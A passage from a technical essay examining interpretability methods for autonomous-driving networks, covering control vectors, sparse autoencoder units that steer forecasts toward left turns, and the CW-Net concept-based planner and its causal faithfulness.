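For an ordinary fitted line, R² equals the squared correlation. Here it can be much lower, because it also depends on whether one unit of τ changes the speed by about one percent. With the 128-unit autoencoder, τ = −50 lowers the speed by roughly 50%, but the convolutional autoencoder requires a much wider range of τ to produce the same changes. Multiplying the convolutional autoencoder's vector by a constant would correct this. The very low R² that Taş and Wagner found when they used moderate speeds as the "low" category may therefore be partly due to the vector's scale.

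The sparse autoencoder raises the correlation only slightly, from 0.988 to 0.993. Its best version has no more units than the layer it encodes, and Taş and Wagner use it to adjust the vectors, not to find new categories.

A more serious difficulty is that several of the vectors point in nearly the same direction.

| Pair of control vectors | Angle, PCA only | Angle, with the 128-unit autoencoder |
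|---|---|---|
| Speed and acceleration | 11.5° | 9.5° |
| Speed and type of road user | 10.9° | 7.8° |
| Acceleration and type of road user | 6.8° | 7.0° |
| Speed and turning direction | 122.6° | 120.6° |

The direction from "pedestrian" to "vehicle" is only 10.9° from the direction of higher speed, so a step along it is also a step 98% as long towards higher speed. Taş and Wagner expect this, since vehicles are usually faster than pedestrians. But if a step towards "vehicle" lengthened a predicted path, it would be unclear whether the network had responded to the type of road user or to speed. Similarly, a step towards "right" is also a step about half as long towards "slow", perhaps because right turns are tighter where people drive on the right.

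Taş and Wagner interpret the straighter response as a sign that the sparse units capture more distinct features. The angles between the control vectors hardly support this, since two of the three small angles shrank further. Their decoding formula may contribute to the shrinkage because it adds the decoder's constant term b_dec to every control vector, which can make the vectors more alike. The term would cancel out if they decoded the two samples separately and then subtracted.

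The method also works less well on Argoverse 2. When Taş and Wagner trained RedMotion on this dataset with tracks as short as Waymo's, the correlation for the PCA-only speed vector was 0.877, compared with 0.988 on Waymo. Probe accuracy for speed was also lower. They conclude that precise control vectors need clearly separated categories. Two datasets are too few to establish how closely probe accuracy and control are related.

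### One unit for left turns in a small Wayformer

Motzkus and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for categories that nobody had defined in advance. Their predictor was a Wayformer, also attention-based, with half the usual number of layers and half the usual layer size. They trained it on four public driving datasets combined and attached the autoencoder to the scene embedding, the vector that the scene encoder passes to the trajectory decoder.

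The autoencoder has 49,152 units, four times the embedding's dimension. For each scene, it keeps the 128 strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. After training, 26,999 units were active in at least some scenes, and the other 22,153 never fired.

Replacing the embedding with the autoencoder's reconstruction already changes the forecast. The closest new path differed from the original most probable path by 0.26 metres on average, about a fifth of the predictor's own average error of 1.35 metres against the recorded paths. Motzkus and colleagues consider this shift low, but it limits what the method can detect. A unit that moves the path by only 10 centimetres would be hard to distinguish from the reconstruction error unless the researcher compared the edited forecast with the forecast from the unedited reconstruction.

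Motzkus and colleagues named units by looking at the scenes that activated them most strongly. Unit 7828 seemed to respond to slight right turns that follow the lane, and unit 21952 to dense traffic with pedestrians on the sidewalk. Unit 23899 seemed to respond to a single scenario, which they took as a sign of possible overfitting. All the top scenes for unit 6958 showed a left turn.

They then raised the activation of unit 6958 in randomly chosen scenes, decoded the altered embedding and let the Wayformer finish its forecast. The predictions shifted strongly towards left turns, whatever the scene. Across the dataset, changing this unit also moved the predictions further from the original path than changing the other units they tested. They measured the distance from the original path to the closest new one, so a high value means that even the closest path had moved away. This distance doesn't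 show where the paths went, so the evidence for "left" comes from the plotted examples. Counting how often the predicted heading turns left at each activation level would have tested the unit's label directly.

Motzkus and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to inspect each unit, which they call tedious and costly, and that some units have no clear meaning. They group correlated units to reduce the work. They also write that thorough benchmarking isn't possible yet, because there are no ground-truth explanations or detailed concept labels to compare the units with.

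They also warn that altered inputs might activate such a unit and so change the predictor's output. Their experiment doesn't show that such inputs exist, because it edits the activations directly, which someone outside the car can't do.

### What a large forced change can prove

When editing unit 6958 produces left turns across many scenes, the trajectory decoder must be able to convert that direction in the embedding into a left turn, which a probe can't establish. But the edit doesn't show that the network uses the unit the same way on ordinary drives, where its activation may be much smaller and other units may carry the same information.

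The invented centroids from earlier, (0.7, 0.3) for cut-ins and (0.2, 0.5) for open roads, show why the size of the change matters. Their difference is (0.5, −0.2). Subtracting it once from a cut-in sample at (0.6, 0.2) gives (0.1, 0.4), an ordinary value for an open road. Subtracting it ten times gives (−4.4, 2.2), far from anything in either category. With Deo and Trivedi's activation function, which multiplies negative sums by 0.1, a unit would need a weighted sum of −44 to reach −4.4, a value the later layers were not trained to handle.

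Taş and Wagner's edits may be this large. PCA normally gives a vector of length 1, so τ = −50 would move the activations by a distance of 50. For RedMotion on the Waymo data, the mean distance between categories is 11.24, or 3.35 if the published figure is a squared distance. If these figures describe the same layer, the edit is between 4 and 15 times that distance. However, the predicted speed changed smoothly with τ and the paths still fit the lanes, which would be surprising if the edits had broken the network.

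Random directions would be a useful comparison here, as they would be for Jeon and colleagues' edits. The edits being compared have to move the embedding the same distance in the predictor's layer, because setting two sparse units to the same value can move it by different distances.

Lowering unit 6958 is a better test of how the network ordinarily uses it than raising it. A researcher can take scenes in which the network already predicts a left turn, lower the unit to its usual value in other scenes, and check whether the network still predicts the turn. If it doesn't, those forecasts depended on the unit. If it does, the result shows only that this unit wasn't necessary, because the network may have the same information elsewhere.

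### A planner whose last step uses named concepts

An engineer can also build the dependence into the network. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes the concept-wrapper network (CW-Net), which showed why the Motional robotaxi was stopping near a cyclist. CW-Net wraps a motion planner, which chooses the car's own path, rather than a trajectory predictor.

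The planner encodes the scene with HiVT, an attention-based network, and its other parts are recurrent and fully connected, so it isn't convolutional. It takes a list of road users, the map and the route as input, which another system prepares from the sensor data.

The original planner generates several candidate paths, computes an embedding for each one in the current scene, and scores each embedding with a final layer. It drives the highest-scoring path. Kenny and colleagues trained it on 80 hours of expert driving, so that paths closer to what a person would drive score higher.

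CW-Net replaces the final layer with two new parts. A concept classifier C converts each embedding into values for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A new scoring layer R′ then receives only these values. With h for the encoded scene, pᵢ for candidate path i and E for the part that combines them, the score is

r′ᵢ = R′(C(E(h, pᵢ)))

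Kenny and colleagues kept the rest of the planner frozen. They trained C on scenario labels and trained R′ to choose the same paths as the original planner. According to MIT News, the training data contained 130 million scenes.

In simulated drives on nuPlan, a planning benchmark, the wrapped and original planners differed by less than 1% on every measure. However, the concept classifier's mean accuracy was just 54%. On average, it found 77% of the scenes with a given concept, but only 23% of its positive predictions were correct.

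### The car trial and the user studies

Kenny and colleagues ran CW-Net in a real car on a closed course and in a private lot. A screen showed the planned path and the concept probabilities. According to Tomov, the planner was an earlier experimental version with notable gaps.

The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The value for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped at that place, with a similar speed profile and similar concept values, so the cone was not the cause.

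At another place, the car got stuck near a pickup and drop-off zone, and the driver thought the zone had stopped it. The screen showed "close to another vehicle". After the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the value for this concept fell and the car set off. This test used a variant of CW-Net in which the concepts run in parallel with the decision instead of determining it, so it is not evidence that decisions depend on the concepts.

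In the cyclist test, the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%, and the planner had no suitable input features for cyclists. The driver noticed the low value and began engaging self-driving mode at lower speeds.

Kenny and colleagues then showed 120 people online reconstructions of the three situations, with either concept explanations or generic ones. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken first theory. The average was 3.37 with concept explanations and 5.46 with generic ones. The concept explanations therefore reduced agreement with the mistaken theory but, as with other user ratings, this does not show that they described the planner accurately.

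The version that *Nature* published in September 2026 includes studies in which people predicted what the car would do. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes one study with nine Motional experts and 30 other people, and another with 99 participants that compared concepts with speed and steering information. The researchers reported that people predicted better with concepts, including during surprising events in the larger study.

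Predicting behaviour is a better test, because a false explanation should usually be less helpful. However, a person was driving when the car recorded the public-road scenes used in the larger study. If participants had to predict that recorded motion, the concepts helped by describing the situation rather than the planner's reasoning, since the planner wasn't controlling the car. The Rundown also notes that nobody has established whether CW-Net reduces crashes, and that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities.

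### Is CW-Net causally faithful?

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the final decision uses only the concept values. This is an accurate description of the main version's architecture. Changing the values from C can change the scores, whereas changing the output of an explanation branch cannot affect the path.

The claim applies only to the choice between candidate paths. Another part of the planner generates these paths without using the concepts, so the concepts can't explain why a safer path wasn't among them. The car's backup systems can also override the choice, as they did for the cyclist. Kenny and colleagues add that CW-Net can't explain why it classifies a scene as similar to those with a given label.

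It is less clear that the value called "approaching stopped vehicle" has only that meaning. R′ scores each candidate path separately, so it can rank one above another only if their concept values differ. But the labels describe the scene, which is the same for every candidate. If C reproduced the labels perfectly, every candidate would have the same concept values and score, and the planner would have no basis for choosing.

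Suppose the planner is approaching a stopped car and has two candidate paths. The classifier's raw value for "approaching stopped vehicle" is 1.2 (77%) for the braking path and 0.4 (60%) for the path that continues at speed. Both values agree with the label. If R′ favours higher values, the planner brakes because of the 0.8 difference, which must come from the paths themselves. Braking paths may get higher values because people usually brake in scenes with this label.

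The phantom stop at the cone therefore has two possible explanations. Kenny and colleagues conclude that the planner incorrectly detected a stopped vehicle. Alternatively, the planner may have chosen a braking path for some other reason, and the concept value rose because that path resembled the way people drive behind stopped vehicles. Removing the cone doesn't distinguish between them. Comparing the concept values for all the candidate paths would help, since a detected vehicle should also raise the value for paths that don't brake.

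A separate MIT News article describes how models with predefined concepts sometimes use other learned information anyway. Researchers who work on similar designs call this information leakage. CW-Net's results would fit this pattern, since its driving hardly changed although more than three quarters of its positive concept answers were wrong on average. The low precision might also result from a poorly chosen threshold, because R′ receives the raw values instead of yes-or-no answers. But raw values make leakage easier. R′ can treat −7 and −9 very differently, even though both appear as 0% after rounding.

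To test the named concept directly, a researcher could lower the activation of "approaching stopped vehicle" by the same amount for every candidate in the scenes with phantom stops and check whether the car still brakes. If R′ is purely linear, this would lower all the scores equally and never change which candidate is chosen. The decision would then depend on the differences between candidates, not on the concept's overall activation.

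### Running these tests on a convolutional predictor

No one appears to have published an activation intervention on a convolutional trajectory predictor. Taş and Wagner's comparison includes a convolutional autoencoder, but it only helps to make the control vector, and the predictor uses attention. In December 2025, Motzkus and colleagues described their study as one of the first to make the internal representations of trajectory predictors more interpretable.

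Control vectors require only labelled samples, a layer's activations and the layers after it, so the method would work unchanged on Deo and Trivedi's network. A researcher could average the 112-number trajectory encoding over left cut-ins, subtract the average over similar scenes without one, and add the difference to the encodings of new samples. Matching the scenes by gap and speed would keep the difference from mostly representing a short gap. The researcher could then check whether the decoder gives braking a higher probability and whether the predicted path for each manoeuvre changes.

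Activations in earlier convolutional layers have positions, so the researcher would also have to choose where to add a vector. Adding it at every position along the road would correspond to a cut-in everywhere at once, so the researcher would have to add it only where the other car is. Because the activation maps have a single column, the researcher could choose the position along the road but not across it.

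A sparse autoencoder could also take the trajectory encoding as input. With the expansion Motzkus and colleagues used, it would have 448 units, few enough for one person to inspect them all. For camera-based predictors, a language model that can process images might do some of this work. The method in the second MIT News article uses such a model to describe the features a sparse autoencoder finds, whereas Motzkus and colleagues had to inspect features manually for traffic scenes.

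CW-Net would need a new design to work with Deo and Trivedi's network, which doesn't score a set of candidate paths. An engineer could make the decoder use the six freeway categories instead of the trajectory encoding. But six yes-or-no values have only 64 combinations, so the network could produce at most 64 different forecasts, and cars travelling at 10 and 25 metres per second could get the same one. Continuous values would allow more forecasts, but the decoder could then learn to infer a car's speed from small differences in the "cut-in left" value.
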